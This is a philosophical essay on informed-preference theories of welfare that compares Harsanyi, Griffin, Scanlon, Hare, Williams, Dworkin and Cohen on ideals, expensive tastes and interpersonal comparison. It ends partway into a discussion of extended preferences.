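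Griffin's other example is adapted from Rawls, who imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Rawls accepted that counting was good for this man. In Griffin's version, the man finds counting terribly boring. He knows that nobody wants the results and that he could be doing something more enjoyable, but he wants to count anyway. This version tests the theory better because pleasure can't be what makes counting good for him. Counting may prevent the anxiety he would feel if he stopped, but a sedative might do that too.

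Harsanyi thought that such a man probably has a psychological disturbance, which would make his preference spurious. He admitted that it can be hard to tell a disturbance from an unusual preference, and said that a disturbance is more plausible the more pointless the behaviour seems. But calling counting pointless means judging that it isn't worth doing, so his diagnosis would depend on a judgement of value. He could rely on other signs instead, such as whether the man wishes he could stop. If the man is calm, has seen several psychiatrists and still wants to count, Harsanyi's theory implies that counting is good for him.

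Heathwood's later theory, which counts only what a person finds appealing, does better here. It implies that the man who enjoys counting gains something from it and that the bored man, who isn't attracted to it, gains nothing. But someone who craves attention usually finds it very appealing, so the theory still counts attention as a benefit to them.

We might give these people wider experience before we accept their preferences. Harsanyi says that a man who has drunk coffee every morning for years can't conclude that it is the best drink for him, because he has tried so few others. Perhaps the grass counter should try chess and hill walking. Requiring wider experience would be a real improvement on Brandt's test, but the grass counter might try both and still prefer counting grass.

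If we want to rule out his preference even then, we have to require him to appreciate what he is choosing. He would have to see that a total nobody wants isn't worth years of boredom. In terms of the formula, we would be correcting his weights by what deserves weight. But then counting is bad for him because it is worth so little, not because his desire would fade once he saw this, though we expect it would. Griffin claims only that this takes us away from the taste model, not that it takes us all the way to the perception model.

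### What would wanting to learn French add?

When the correction is this strong, a desire may add little to a person's reasons, as Scanlon's question about learning French shows. Suppose a woman has a good ear for languages, free time and a job offer in Lyon, and would want to learn French if she fully appreciated what it would bring her. On Scanlon's view, her reason to learn it comes from those benefits rather than from the desire.

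We can check this by considering the benefits and the desire separately. If she were too tired this winter to feel enthusiastic about anything, the job and the new friends would still be just as good a reason to learn French. But if she would never meet a French speaker or enjoy a French book, her wish to learn would look rather like the wish to count grass.

Her attitudes still matter. One benefit is enjoyment, and she will enjoy French novels only if she is the kind of person who likes novels. Scanlon's argument shows that a desire she doesn't yet have isn't what makes French good for her, but it leaves open how much of the good depends on what she is like.

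The desire also belongs to a better-informed version of her, whose wants may not suit the woman as she is. Griffin described a man who dislikes caviar but would love it if he trained his palate. Harsanyi replied that the man's informed preference is for caviar *with a trained palate*, so serving him caviar tonight wouldn't satisfy it. That reply answers the caviar case, but Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, worries that a perfectly rational version of someone might have quite different interests, so that satisfying its preferences wouldn't appeal to the actual person.

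Some philosophers therefore ask what the informed self would want *for* the actual self. But Fanciullo also notes that a person may prefer to suffer some harm in someone else's place without being irrational, and an informed self might want this for the actual self too. We could tell the informed self to consider only what is good for the actual person, but that would rely on an idea of what is good for someone, which the theory was supposed to explain.

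### Correcting the facts behind an ideal

Imagine an old man who has fallen on the stairs but won't let his children help him up to bed. He thinks it is shameful to depend on anyone, and he also believes they would resent helping him. The children can correct that belief by telling him, truthfully, that they would be glad to help. If his refusal depended on the belief, he will now let them. An observer with no view about whether dependence is shameful could make the same correction. But if he knows they would be glad to help and still refuses, Harsanyi's method has nothing left to correct, and the man's informed preference is to crawl up the stairs alone. To show him that he is making a mistake, the children have to dispute his ideal by arguing that it isn't shameful to accept help from people who love you.

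The second diner's ideal changed in this way when her friend persuaded her that killing cattle is wrong even when it is painless, though she learned no new facts about cattle. A theorist who corrected only her factual beliefs would have concluded that her informed preference was to eat the beef. But she considers her present view better informed, because she now sees something she had missed.

The friend may have corrected an error of reasoning, since the diner had objected to painlessly killing a healthy dog while accepting the same treatment of cattle. But the diner could also have made her views consistent by dropping her objection to killing the dog. She changed her mind about cattle instead because she was surer of her view about the dog, and consistency did not require her to be surer of that view.

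Brandt's test could change her ideal without giving her any reason to change it. Picturing the slaughterhouse every morning for a month might put her brother off steak for good, and picturing what she was missing might weaken her resolve. His desire for steak and her desire to abstain would then both fail the test, though neither would have learned whether killing animals is wrong. She wants her refusal to stand only if her argument is sound, and neither Harsanyi nor Brandt would check it.

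### What a person's own response can settle

A defender of informed preferences can accept much of this and say that value still leaves many choices open. Harsanyi imagines Peter, who could become a good mathematician or a good historian. Mathematics would make better use of his gift for abstract reasoning, but he chooses history because it attracts him more. An observer might say that Peter has misjudged his abilities, his chances of a job or how long his interest will last. But Harsanyi thinks it would be quite inappropriate to say that Peter chose wrongly because mathematics is intrinsically more valuable, if Peter has no desire to choose by that standard. This is persuasive largely because both careers are worth having. If Peter had chosen to count blades of grass, it would be much easier to accept that he was wrong to choose the less valuable activity.

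Scanlon can agree about Peter. He says that nobody can pursue every worthwhile end, so it matters which ones a person has taken up. Once Peter has made history his aim, success in it makes his life better in a way that success in mathematics would not. So even in an account that starts from value, a person's response helps determine what makes their life better, but only among aims worth having.

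Scanlon considers someone who devoted years to a political movement and then joined an opposing group. If only one of the two causes is worthwhile, only its success makes his life better. If both are, the effect of each one's success on his life depends on such things as how much time and effort he gave to it. Applying this account requires judging whether each cause is worthwhile.

Harsanyi denied that value comes before desire. Scanlon had argued that people want friendship, knowledge and other "substantive goods" because they understand that these things are good for them. Harsanyi replied that people learn from experience that friendship is good, because friends give them company, support and fun. He argued that friendship would have no intrinsic value for solitary creatures who couldn't enjoy each other's company, even if they saw that having someone to help them was useful. He concluded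 that such things are good for humans because humans share a desire for them.

The solitary creatures show that what is good for a creature depends on what it is like. But they have no desire for company, no need for it and no capacity to enjoy it, so the example doesn't show that the missing desire is what matters. A lonely man who has stopped wanting friends may still need them and be able to enjoy them, and friends would probably do him good.

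Harsanyi would say that the grass counter would want friends if he were better informed, and that we can reasonably infer this from what most knowledgeable people want. But the grass counter has presumably heard of friendship. If shared human desires determine what is good for him, they are a standard separate from his own preferences. If they are only evidence of what he would want, he may be an exception.

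Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, defends a more modest correction based on what he calls informed preferences. These may rest on incomplete information and be partly inconsistent, and how much information is enough may depend on the person and the choice. He doesn't defend theories based on "ideal" preferences, the ones a person would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. He classifies a definition that Harsanyi gave in 1982 as one of these theories.

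Critics object that wanting something doesn't make it good for you, however well informed you are. Fumagalli replies that a defender of the informed-preference view can accept that health and friendship are good for people in themselves, as long as the defender explains this by people's informed preferences for them. He adds that most cases are not in dispute, since people often have informed preferences for things that most theories count as good for them. He also says that rival theories have disputed cases.

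The first reply shows that the view is coherent, but it assumes the order of explanation that Griffin rejects. The second reply is a fair defence of using informed preferences in practice, because an economist comparing two bus routes need not worry about people who want to count blades of grass. But we would expect preferences and values to agree, as they do when people want friends and friends are good for them, whichever one explains the other.

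Fumagalli also argues that satisfying informed and consistent preferences tends to bring people "higher welfare-relevant payoffs". This argument requires a way to measure the payoffs. If a payoff is progress towards the person's own further goals, the argument works for Ron and the warden, who were wrong about means. It doesn't help with the grass counter, because if he is wrong about anything, he is wrong about ends. If the payoffs are things like health and enjoyment, counted whether or not the person wants them, they are a separate standard of value. Fumagalli accepts that economists who reconstruct people's preferences typically rely on evaluative assumptions about welfare. He attributes this to the notion of welfare itself, not to a fault in his theory. He may be right, but the correction then isn't neutral about value.

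### Is there a consistent chooser to uncover?

Griffin objects that correcting facts and logic is not enough. Other critics doubt that most people have consistent preferences for economists to recover. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe a 1990 experiment in which Kahneman, Knetsch and Richard Thaler offered students coffee mugs. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money. Others received a mug first and said whether they would sell it for each of the same sums. Either way, a student would leave with a mug or with money. But the choosers valued the mug at a median of $3.12 and the sellers at $7.12, perhaps because the sellers were thinking about losing something.

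Many economists treat differences like this as mistakes and try to reconstruct what people would have chosen without them. Hausman calls this preference purification. Infante and colleagues argue that it treats people as rational agents trapped inside psychological shells. They object that nobody has explained how such an agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent. Valuing a mug at $3.12 when choosing and $7.12 when selling may be irrational, but that doesn't tell us which price is wrong. They contrast this with households that pay more than they need to for the same energy. This mistake is fairly clear because the tariffs can be ranked objectively by price, whereas mugs and money have no such ranking.

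They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but is otherwise like an ordinary man called Joe. In a cafeteria, Joe's decision to take a slice of cream cake depends on how prominently the staff display it. It is hard to see why SuperReasoner would be immune to this influence. He knows exactly what the cake will do to his arteries and how much he will enjoy it. But if the two considerations seem about equally important to him, this knowledge doesn't settle whether he should take a slice, and the position of the cake might determine his choice.

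Defenders of purification reply that it doesn't require an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality (how people reason) from structural rationality (whether their attitudes fit together) and argues that purification requires only the latter. Fumagalli makes a similar reply, using a method developed by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. They rank one option above another for a person if she never chooses the second when the first is available, however the choice is framed. If her choices vary with the framing, they leave the ranking open unless she has misunderstood her options. For a student who would give both prices for a mug, this yields a range of values instead of a single true one.

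This position is sensible, but it means correction often stops early. The student can learn from a consistency check that her two prices don't fit together, but not which one to change. Similarly, the second diner couldn't use consistency to decide whether to revise her view of cattle or of dogs.

Hausman can accept such gaps more easily, because he thinks preferences are at most evidence of welfare, and evidence can be imprecise. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, in *On the Econ within* (2016), acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise. But anyone who treats preferences as evidence of welfare needs a separate idea of what welfare is.

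### A cold drink and a lottery ticket

In *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*, Sugden (2005) asks what economists should do if many preferences can't be made consistent. He calls preferences "considered" if they are coherent and stable under experience and reflection. Many preferences seem to fail this test, since people in experiments who choose between the same two options twice within a few minutes change their choice about a quarter of the time.

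Sugden imagines going into a shop for a newspaper on a hot day and passing a cabinet of cold, sweet drinks. He is thirsty but normally dislikes sweet drinks, and he can't tell which feeling is stronger. He buys one, though he wouldn't have if the shop had put them on a lower shelf. His preference is unconsidered, but he still values being able to satisfy it. A critic may say that merely wanting a drink is no reason for getting it. Sugden replies that many people value being able to satisfy their desires as they feel them, and see no need to justify this further. He says this judgement *is* considered, even though the preferences it protects are not.

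He tests the idea on another Joe, who can pay £11 for a lottery ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of winning £1,000, and can later sell it back for £9. Joe likes risk when he is unhappy and avoids it when he is happy, and he can't predict his moods. If Joe buys in one mood and sells in the other, he loses £2. Might he do better if someone took away his option to sell, or his option to buy?

Sugden assigns a value of 0 to not buying the ticket and −1 to buying and then selling it, whatever Joe's mood. Keeping the ticket is worth 2 to unhappy Joe and −2 to happy Joe. In this example, Joe is unhappy at first and buys if he can, with an even chance that he will later be happy and want to sell. If he is free to buy and sell, the expected value is 0.5 by unhappy Joe's preferences and −1.5 by happy Joe's. If he can't sell, the values are 2 and −2, and if he can't buy, both are 0. If unhappy Joe's preferences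 have a weight of α and happy Joe's have a weight of 1 − α, full freedom is worth 2α − 1.5, a ban on selling is worth 4α − 2, and a ban on buying is worth 0. Freedom beats the ban on selling only if α is below ¼, and beats the ban on buying only if α is above ¾, so no value of α makes freedom the best of the three.

Adding up satisfied preferences therefore can't explain why Joe might want both options. Sugden's explanation is that the continuing Joe is whichever Joe is acting at the time. He bought when he wanted to buy, and later sold when he wanted to sell. He values the opportunity to do as he wants, and the option to sell adds to that opportunity because in some moods he would rather have £9 than the ticket.

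This is a good defence of letting Joe trade, but it doesn't show that losing £2 made him better off. Sugden doesn't claim that it did, since he has replaced preference satisfaction with opportunity as the standard of value. He admits in *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent* that this approach has not yet found much favour in economics or philosophy.

It also depends on how people regard their own wants. Sugden allows for exceptions, such as when a drinker supports laws against making serious decisions while drunk. The second diner might want an exception for bacon. If her hotel stopped frying it, she would have one fewer opportunity and be glad. We have to ask what she thinks of her wants to find out which opportunities to satisfy them matter to her.

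### Leaving people alone

People who take preferences as given often do so because they dislike paternalism. If an economist says people would be better off with something they don't want, officials may force it on them. Griffin thinks this worry partly explains why economists rely on actual preferences, but he warns against confusing respect for someone's autonomy with concern for the quality of their life. Scanlon makes a similar point about theories of social choice, which treat people's preferences as sovereign because a society's decisions should be based on what its members prefer. These theories need not claim that each member's life goes better when the society does what that member prefers.

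Harsanyi gave two reasons for defining a person's interests by that person's own informed preferences. The first is the moral objection that asking a competent adult to live by our values instead of his own would be an unacceptable imposition. This is true, but it concerns what we may ask of him. The old man's children can think that he would be better off with a stairlift and also that they have no right to install one.

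His second reason is that we have no rational grounds for measuring someone else's interests by our preferences, and he found it hard to imagine an argument for doing so. This reason does bear on welfare, but the children are telling their father that there is nothing shameful in being helped, not offering their preferences as the measure of his interests. Their father may come to agree with them.

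In discussing policy, Harsanyi distinguished what is in a person's interests from what others may force on him. He thought that in a democracy, force is justified only if a person's behaviour would do him utterly intolerable damage or seriously harm innocent bystanders, although people may refuse to buy an alcoholic another drink. On this view, even officials who knew exactly which of a person's preferences were mistaken would usually have no right to override them.

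Officials can also make the opposite mistake and present a judgement about someone's welfare as respect for his choice. Infante and colleagues discuss Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who want planners to "nudge" people towards better choices and say that this will make people better off "as judged by themselves". A parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate makes no such claim. The child really wants and enjoys the chocolate, but the parent puts a balanced diet first. A cafeteria manager who hides the cream cake from Joe may be doing much the same. Unless she has evidence that Joe would agree, she should admit that she thinks fruit is better for him and let him answer.

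Harsanyi also noticed that anyone who corrects another person's preferences on their behalf has to estimate that person's informed preferences from the best information he has himself, which may be wrong. But the vet can tell the warden about the botulism and see what he asks for, instead of working out what he would want if he were fully informed.

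## Should ideals be weighed as interests against other people's wants?

Once the warden knows about the botulism, he asks the council to let fresh water into the marsh. A farmer wants the same water for his barley, and there isn't enough for both. Neither man is wrong about the facts. The council could ask how strongly each of them wants the water, add the preferences of anyone else who cares, and favor the side with the larger total. This procedure is want-regarding in Barry's sense, and it gives the warden's ideal the same standing as the farmer's interest in his crop. The Oxford moral philosopher R. M. Hare at first kept ideals and interests apart but later defended a version of this procedure.

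### Hare's fanatic

Hare (1963), in *Toleration and Fanaticism*, a chapter of *Freedom and Reason*, held that morality in the broader sense includes pursuing ideals as well as reconciling interests. The chapter is about people who trample on others' interests for an ideal, and what a liberal can say to them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains that Hare's main argument in the book depends on the meaning of "ought". He thought that anyone who sincerely says a person ought to do something wants that person to do it, and must make the same judgment about every case with the same general features, whoever is involved. Suppose Arthur owes money to Bill, Bill owes money to Carol, and the law lets creditors imprison their debtors. If Bill says only that he *will* imprison Arthur, Hare has no argument against him. But if Bill says he *ought* to, he has to accept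 that Carol ought to imprison him, which he presumably doesn't want. The argument applies even if Bill owes nothing, because he would still have to be willing to go to prison if he were in Arthur's position.

A fanatic, in Hare's sense, is willing to be treated the way he thinks others should be. For example, he thinks debtors deserve a hard time and would accept the same treatment himself. Hare's most extreme example was a Nazi who would want the Nazis to kill him if he turned out to be Jewish. In 1963, Hare admitted that his argument couldn't move such people, though he thought there were few of them.

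In *Interests and Moral Ideals*, Berki objected that Hare had separated interests from ideals too rigidly, with a good person putting everyone's interests above ideals and a fanatic doing the reverse. The woman who campaigned for forty years to close the slaughterhouse is hard to place in this scheme because her ideal has become one of her main interests.

By the time of *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare counted both as preferences. He now said that an ideal is a universal preference about how everyone should live or be treated, whoever they turn out to be. *John Hare’s God’s Command, 4.3.3, “Ideals”*, Moral Apologetics' summary of part of a book by Hare's son, describes morality itself as such an ideal if a person prefers that everyone, including her, live morally whether or not she goes on preferring it. The second diner's wish that her refusal continue even after a pill has the same form.

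Hare argued that anyone deciding what ought to happen must imagine being each of the people affected, with that person's preferences, and give all those preferences equal weight. Suppose that ten debtors each want to stay out of prison with a strength of 50, and that one creditor wants them punished with a strength of 80. The creditor has to weigh his 80 against their combined 500. His ideal would prevail only if he cared about it so much that he would serve all ten sentences himself, one after another, rather than let the debtors off. Hare thought that such a person was possible but very unlikely. He believed that most people who say they would accept the punishment haven't imagined it properly, and he accused them of a kind of imprudence.

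This reply works well against a lone fanatic but less well against a large group. If 600 townspeople each have a preference of only strength 1 for punishing the debtors, the total is 600 and the ten debtors go to prison, even though none of the townspeople would spend a night in a cell for the ideal. Hare could have avoided this by counting only what people want for their own lives, and he sometimes wrote as if he did. But he called the question unfinished business, and he still believed that a full account "would assign weight to all preferences". Harsanyi, also a utilitarian, excluded antisocial preferences such as malice. That would rule out spite, but the townspeople may sincerely believe that they are defending justice.

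Hare also claimed that it is a kind of egoism to let one's own ideals override other people's stronger or more common preferences. This is true of some zealots, but the second diner doesn't think her objection is what makes slaughter wrong. Her preference also fits oddly into Hare's method, which requires us to imagine being in every position, including the cow's, and so counts the cattle's preferences too. If the council counts them, it has already taken her argument into account, and her own feelings add very little. If it doesn't, giving her feelings some weight won't answer her complaint that it ignored the cattle.

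### One satisfaction among others

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams, a former pupil of Hare's, described George, a chemist with poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the post will go to someone who will pursue the research much more eagerly. A utilitarian would tell him to take the job, since his family would be better off and the weapons would probably arrive more slowly.

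Williams objected to how the utilitarian wants George to think about refusing, though he didn't say that George must be right to refuse. The utilitarian counts George's opposition as something that would make him unhappy in the job, alongside his salary and his wife's worries. Williams asked how anyone could regard a project around which he has built his life as "one satisfaction among others", and a dispensable one, just because other people's plans have changed the result of the calculation.

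Giving George's conviction a higher number, as a utilitarian might offer to do, wouldn't help. Suppose the council tells the campaigner that it scored her wish to close the slaughterhouse at 500, higher than anyone else's, but that the town's liking for cheap beef totaled 510. She can accept that she lost the decision but not the council's description of what she was doing for forty years, because she wasn't trying to obtain 500 units of anything for herself. Whether she sacrificed her own good is a separate question.

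Hare's best reply uses his distinction between two levels of moral thinking. At the critical level, a person weighs everyone's preferences with full information and no bias, as Hare imagined an archangel would. At the intuitive level, she follows fairly simple principles and feels strongly about them. Since real people are short of time and good at deceiving themselves, someone thinking critically will usually conclude that they should hold firm principles rather than recalculate whenever they are tempted. On this view, George and the campaigner are right to have commitments they won't easily trade, because a world of people like them goes better.

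Williams answered in 1988 that such commitments are ways of seeing a situation, and that a person can't see it that way while also taking the archangel's view, in which her commitments are only means to satisfying preferences. Hare had anticipated the objection and compared the moral agent to a commander in battle, who can think at once about tactics, victory, and principles such as economy of force that he learned in training.

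The comparison works for rules of thumb. A commander values economy of force because it wins battles, and he will drop it without regret when it doesn't. But Hare wanted his principles to be more than rules of thumb. He thought people should feel some compunction even when they break one for good reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that someone can keep that feeling while believing that all that matters is how many preferences she satisfies. The campaigner's case is harder still, because she thinks the animals' lives matter in themselves. If she came to see her commitment only as a way to satisfy more preferences overall, she would have lost the belief that made her campaign.

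Yet the fanatic has also built his life around a commitment, and if that exempted a project from weighing, the man who wants debtors punished could claim the exemption too. Williams's argument is persuasive about what a theory can require of the person who has the commitment. But the farmer and the people who buy cheap beef haven't built their lives around the campaigner's cause, so the argument doesn't show that they must give it extra weight.

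### The monument and the meal

In *Preference and urgency*, written two decades before his lecture on well-being, Scanlon (1975) discussed what other people owe to someone with an ideal. He observed that almost any theory of right and wrong needs some standard for comparing an action's effects on different people. A subjective standard depends only on those people's preferences, while an objective standard also depends on what the preferences are for.

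Scanlon imagined a man who would go without a decent diet in order to build a monument to his god. If stronger preferences create stronger claims to help, the man has a stronger claim to help with the monument than with getting enough to eat. If we can also compare the strength of preferences between people, his claim to help with the monument might outrank a hungry neighbour's claim to food. Scanlon thought this was plainly wrong. The man's willingness to go hungry shows how much the monument matters to him, but it doesn't make his claim to help with it as strong as a claim to food.

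In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel similarly argued that if he has a bad headache, anyone has a reason to want it to stop. But if he badly wants to climb Kilimanjaro, other people have very little reason to care whether he gets to the top, even though he may have a stronger reason to get there than to get rid of a headache.

Defenders of the subjective standard can say that this is paternalistic. If the monument matters more to the man than food does, a benefactor who insists on giving him food seems to be following her own priorities instead of his. This is a fair complaint against a friend. Scanlon later said that friends and relatives may have reason to help someone become an artist or a labour organiser even if it will leave her worse off. But the monument builder is making a claim on strangers, who have projects of their own and may worship another god or none. His claim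 is much stronger if he only wants them to leave him alone while he builds on his own land with his own money.

Scanlon found the reasons for preferring an objective standard inconclusive and possibly circular. We say that strangers should help with food and not with monuments because food is more urgent, but we may call it more urgent only because we already think strangers should help with it. One way to avoid the circularity is to appeal to the fact that people with very different ideals all need to eat. The builder can justify a claim to food, but not a claim to stone, to people who think his god doesn't exist. This explanation doesn't require anyone to judge monuments unimportant, but it assumes that claims of justice should rest on reasons that people with different ideals can share, which the builder may dispute.

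He also has a better argument for the monument than his own hunger. If his god exists and wants a monument, other people have a reason to help build it, and they would have this reason even if he had never wanted one. His willingness to starve is evidence of his sincerity, but it gives his neighbours almost no reason to think he is right.

### The theatre and the pool

The builder wants something for his own project, but many ideals are about what other people should do or have. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a calculation of the general welfare should leave out ideals of this second kind. BLTC Research's *Preference* explains his distinction: a personal preference is about what I do or get, and an external preference is about what other people do or get. Dworkin thought that a government that counted external preferences would fail to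 give its citizens equal consideration, because it would count some people's wants twice.

One of his examples was a town that has to choose between a theatre and a swimming pool. Suppose five of its eleven residents want to use the theatre and four want to use the pool. The other two wouldn't use either, but they prefer the pool because they think sport is nobler than drama. All the preferences are equally strong.

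| | Theatre | Pool |
|---|---|---|
| Residents who would use it | 5 | 4 |
| Residents who think sport nobler | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 6 |

The theatre wins 5 to 4 if the council counts only personal preferences, but the pool wins 6 to 5 if it also counts the two ideals. Dworkin objects that each swimmer then benefits from both her own preference and that of someone who approves of her.

The council has not counted anything twice in the ordinary sense, because eleven residents have produced eleven entries. H. L. A. Hart made this point in a 1979 reply to Dworkin. The council would double count if it entered each of the four swimmers once for wanting to swim and again for admiring sport, which would give the pool 4 + 4 + 2 = 10. It can avoid this by giving each resident one entry.

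A preference that merely repeats other people's would be closer to what Dworkin had in mind. Suppose the two non-swimmers don't care about sport and want the pool only because their friends want it. Their preference would lapse if the friends lost interest, so it adds no new reason for building the pool. But non-swimmers who admire sport would still want a pool if all four swimmers gave up swimming, and they might hope it would encourage people to start again. Their preference therefore doesn't just repeat the swimmers', even though it supports the same result.

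Dworkin's charge is better understood as a complaint about influence. The four swimmers get their way over five theatregoers because two bystanders admire what they do. If there were five swimmers and four theatregoers, and the bystanders thought swimming vulgar, the swimmers would lose because of other people's contempt. Dworkin was thinking of racial prejudice, where the problem is more serious than it may seem with a pool. If white voters want black citizens to have less and the government counts that preference in the total, then how much a black citizen's wants count in the end depends on what her neighbours think of her.

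He later gave an argument that applies to such cases. Suppose many people love a woman called Sarah and want her preferences to count twice as much as anyone else's. A utilitarian who gave weight to their wish would help make Sarah count for more than one. But his theory says everybody counts equally, so he has to reject the view that Sarah matters more and can't let it affect the sum. The same reasoning excludes a racist's view that some people matter less. It doesn't exclude the view of the two admirers of sport, who can agree that swimmers and theatregoers matter equally and still think swimming is a better way to spend an evening.

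Excluding every external preference therefore seems too sweeping, and critics say that it silences moral judgement. The two residents help to pay for whatever the town builds, yet the council would ignore their only opinion about it. When the second diner wrote to the council about school canteens, she was saying what other people should eat, so under Dworkin's rule the council should count only what she wants for her own lunch. It would also have to ignore a wish that the town be fairer to people who can't afford the theatre. Chang (2000) discusses political and moral preferences under a separate heading from external ones in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, which suggests that the category needs dividing.

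But even if their ideals are not counted, the two residents can still argue at the meeting that sport is nobler. If they persuade two of the theatregoers, who decide they would rather swim, the personal preferences will favour the pool by 6 to 3. Counting the ideals is in one respect less respectful, because it adds two to the pool's total whether the argument for them is excellent or absurd. If sport is nobler and this matters to the town, all eleven residents have a reason to favour the pool. If sport isn't nobler, it is hard to see why two people's mistaken belief should decide what gets built.

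The critics are right about votes, however. In an election, the two residents vote as citizens, in Sagoff's sense, and each has a right to an equal say in what the town ought to do. A 6 to 5 result can therefore be a fair decision to build the pool. The council would be wrong only if it took the result to show that the pool benefits more people, because five residents wanted to use the theatre and four wanted to use the pool. Dworkin knew that elections can't separate the two kinds of preference. He wanted rights to protect people from decisions whose outcome probably depended on contempt for them, and such rights don't silence any voter.

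### Who should pay for a costly ideal?

The same difficulty arises when an ideal makes someone's own life expensive. John Rawls measured fair shares by primary goods, such as liberties, income and wealth, rather than by satisfaction. Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, quotes Rawls's 1982 defence of this measure. Rawls imagines one person who is satisfied with milk, bread and beans, and another who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. If justice required equal satisfaction, the second would have to receive a larger income. He argues that citizens help to form their own ends and can take responsibility for them, and that demanding extra money for the wine drinker treats people as "passive carriers of desires".

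G. A. Cohen agreed that this defeats equality of welfare, but he didn't think it justified Rawls's measure. He thought it mattered whether people had chosen their expensive tastes or were stuck with them through bad luck. Cohen imagined Paul, who loves photography, and Fred, who loves fishing. Fishing is cheap and photography is not, so Paul's life is much less pleasant. Because Paul hates fishing and can't help it, Cohen thought an egalitarian should subsidise his photography. He would refuse a subsidy to Louis, a character of Dworkin's who had deliberately trained himself to need old claret and plovers' eggs. He added that Rawls seemed inconsistent, since Rawls refused to reward effort because a person's talents and opportunities influence it, yet held people fully responsible for tastes they had only "some part" in forming.

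The two diners show where ideals cause problems for this line. Suppose their office canteen charges £2 extra for a meal without beef. Rawls would compensate neither of them. Cohen's 1989 theory would compensate the first diner, who can't help her palate, but whether it would compensate the second is less clear. Cohen said that equality of opportunity for welfare gives no compensation to someone who chose to forgo welfare out of devotion to an ideal, and his own theory also depended on choice. But the second diner didn't choose to find the argument about killing convincing, any more than she would choose to be convinced by a geometry proof. She could stop believing it only by finding something wrong with it, and the extra charge isn't evidence of a flaw.

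Cohen changed his mind about such cases in "Expensive taste rides again", his chapter in *Dworkin and his critics* (2004). He distinguished brute tastes, which don't depend on any judgement that their objects are valuable, from judgemental tastes, which do. As *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment* (2009) explains, he held that people have a claim to compensation for expensive judgemental tastes even if they chose to develop them, because it is unreasonable to expect them not to. This left people responsible only for expensive brute tastes that they chose to develop.

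This fits the woman who loves Bartók. She worked at her taste for ten years, so the 1989 theory seems to class her with Louis. But she did so because she thought the quartets were good, and it would be strange to tell her she should have turned away from something good because the tickets were expensive. Dworkin had been willing to compensate people for cravings they wish they didn't have, because he regarded these as handicaps, but she doesn't wish to lose her love of Bartók. Cohen had already answered in 1989 that such a person can be glad of her taste and still think it bad luck that it is expensive.

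*Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment* objects that Cohen can't find a morally important difference between the chosen tastes he would compensate and those he wouldn't. Most people who train themselves to like something think there is some good in it, and even Louis may have believed that claret is worth studying. If his belief is enough to justify compensation, Cohen has to compensate him for his taste for plovers' eggs after all, and Cohen's theory moves back towards the equality of welfare that he had rejected.

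Other people can also lose a lot. Suppose the council gives the woman and her neighbour £50 each for evenings out, and that an evening out does each of them the same amount of good. A quartet concert costs £50 and the neighbour's darts cost £5, so she gets one evening and he gets ten. To equalise their evenings, the council would have to give her about £91 and him about £9, or about 1.8 evenings each. She would gain less than one evening and he would lose more than eight. Cohen allowed other values to limit his principle, so he needn't insist on full equality here, but he does have to say that the neighbour's ten evenings were unfair to her.

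The woman's reasons for her preference partly support both Rawls and Cohen. They support Rawls because someone who has reasons for a preference is not a passive carrier of desires. She can say why the quartets are worth hearing and change her mind if someone raises a good objection. A man with an unshakeable craving can't do this, so he has the better excuse. The same reasons support Cohen because they make it unfair to blame her for not preferring darts. The price of a ticket is no evidence that Bartók's quartets are less worth hearing, so she couldn't honestly change her opinion to save money.

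But even if she isn't to blame for having an expensive taste, her neighbour may not be obliged to pay for it. If he owes her money because her life contains fewer good evenings than his, then someone who can't help having an equally costly brute taste has the same claim, and her judgement about the music does nothing to strengthen hers. If he owes her money because she sincerely believes that the music is worthwhile, then he also owes the monument builder the stone for his monument. Rawls therefore has the stronger case on who should pay, at least when the person has a fair income and the ideal is her own to pursue.

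She could instead argue that the quartets are worth supporting because they are good, and she might persuade her neighbour. But that would be a reason to make concerts cheaper for everyone rather than to give her £91. The lower prices would also be for people who have never heard of Bartók, and for her neighbour even if he or she still dislikes the music.

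## Can lives guided by different ideals be compared by preference?

To divide the council's money between concerts and darts, we assumed that an evening out does the woman and her neighbour the same amount of good. It is hard to say what could make this true on a preference-satisfaction theory. She prefers quartets to darts and he prefers the reverse, but we can't tell from either ranking how her best evening compares with his.

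In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) hold that any theory of welfare must allow some comparisons between people, because some are obvious. Someone who gives $5 to a malaria charity loses much less than a child can expect to gain from the mosquito net it pays for. A hedonist can explain this by comparing their pleasures and pains. A preference-satisfaction theorist has only a separate preference ordering for each person, and nothing obviously connects one ordering to the other.

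Ideals make the problem worse. In an example Greaves and Lederman take from the philosopher John Broome, Olga values intellectual achievement more than high earnings, and Neil values high earnings more. Suppose Olga is an academic, Neil is a banker, and each ranks both lives, including the values that go with them.

| Life | Olga's ranking | Neil's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| An academic who values scholarship | First | Second |
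| A banker who values high earnings | Second | First |

Both have the life they rank first, so we can't tell from the table who is better off. If they differed only over pears and apples, they could easily agree that Olga does as well with her pear as Neil does with his apple. But Olga sees little value in a banker's high salary, even for someone who wants one, and Neil thinks the same about scholarship.

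### Preferring to be someone else

Harsanyi tried to solve the problem with what are now called extended preferences. These rank being one person, with that person's outlook, against being another person with theirs. Suppose Makena prefers meat to fish and Laurence prefers fish to meat. Makena may also prefer being herself and eating meat to being Laurence, with Laurence's tastes, and eating fish. If so, her preference compares her dinner with Laurence's. If she can also rank gambles between such lives, we can compare how much each of them would gain from a better dinner.

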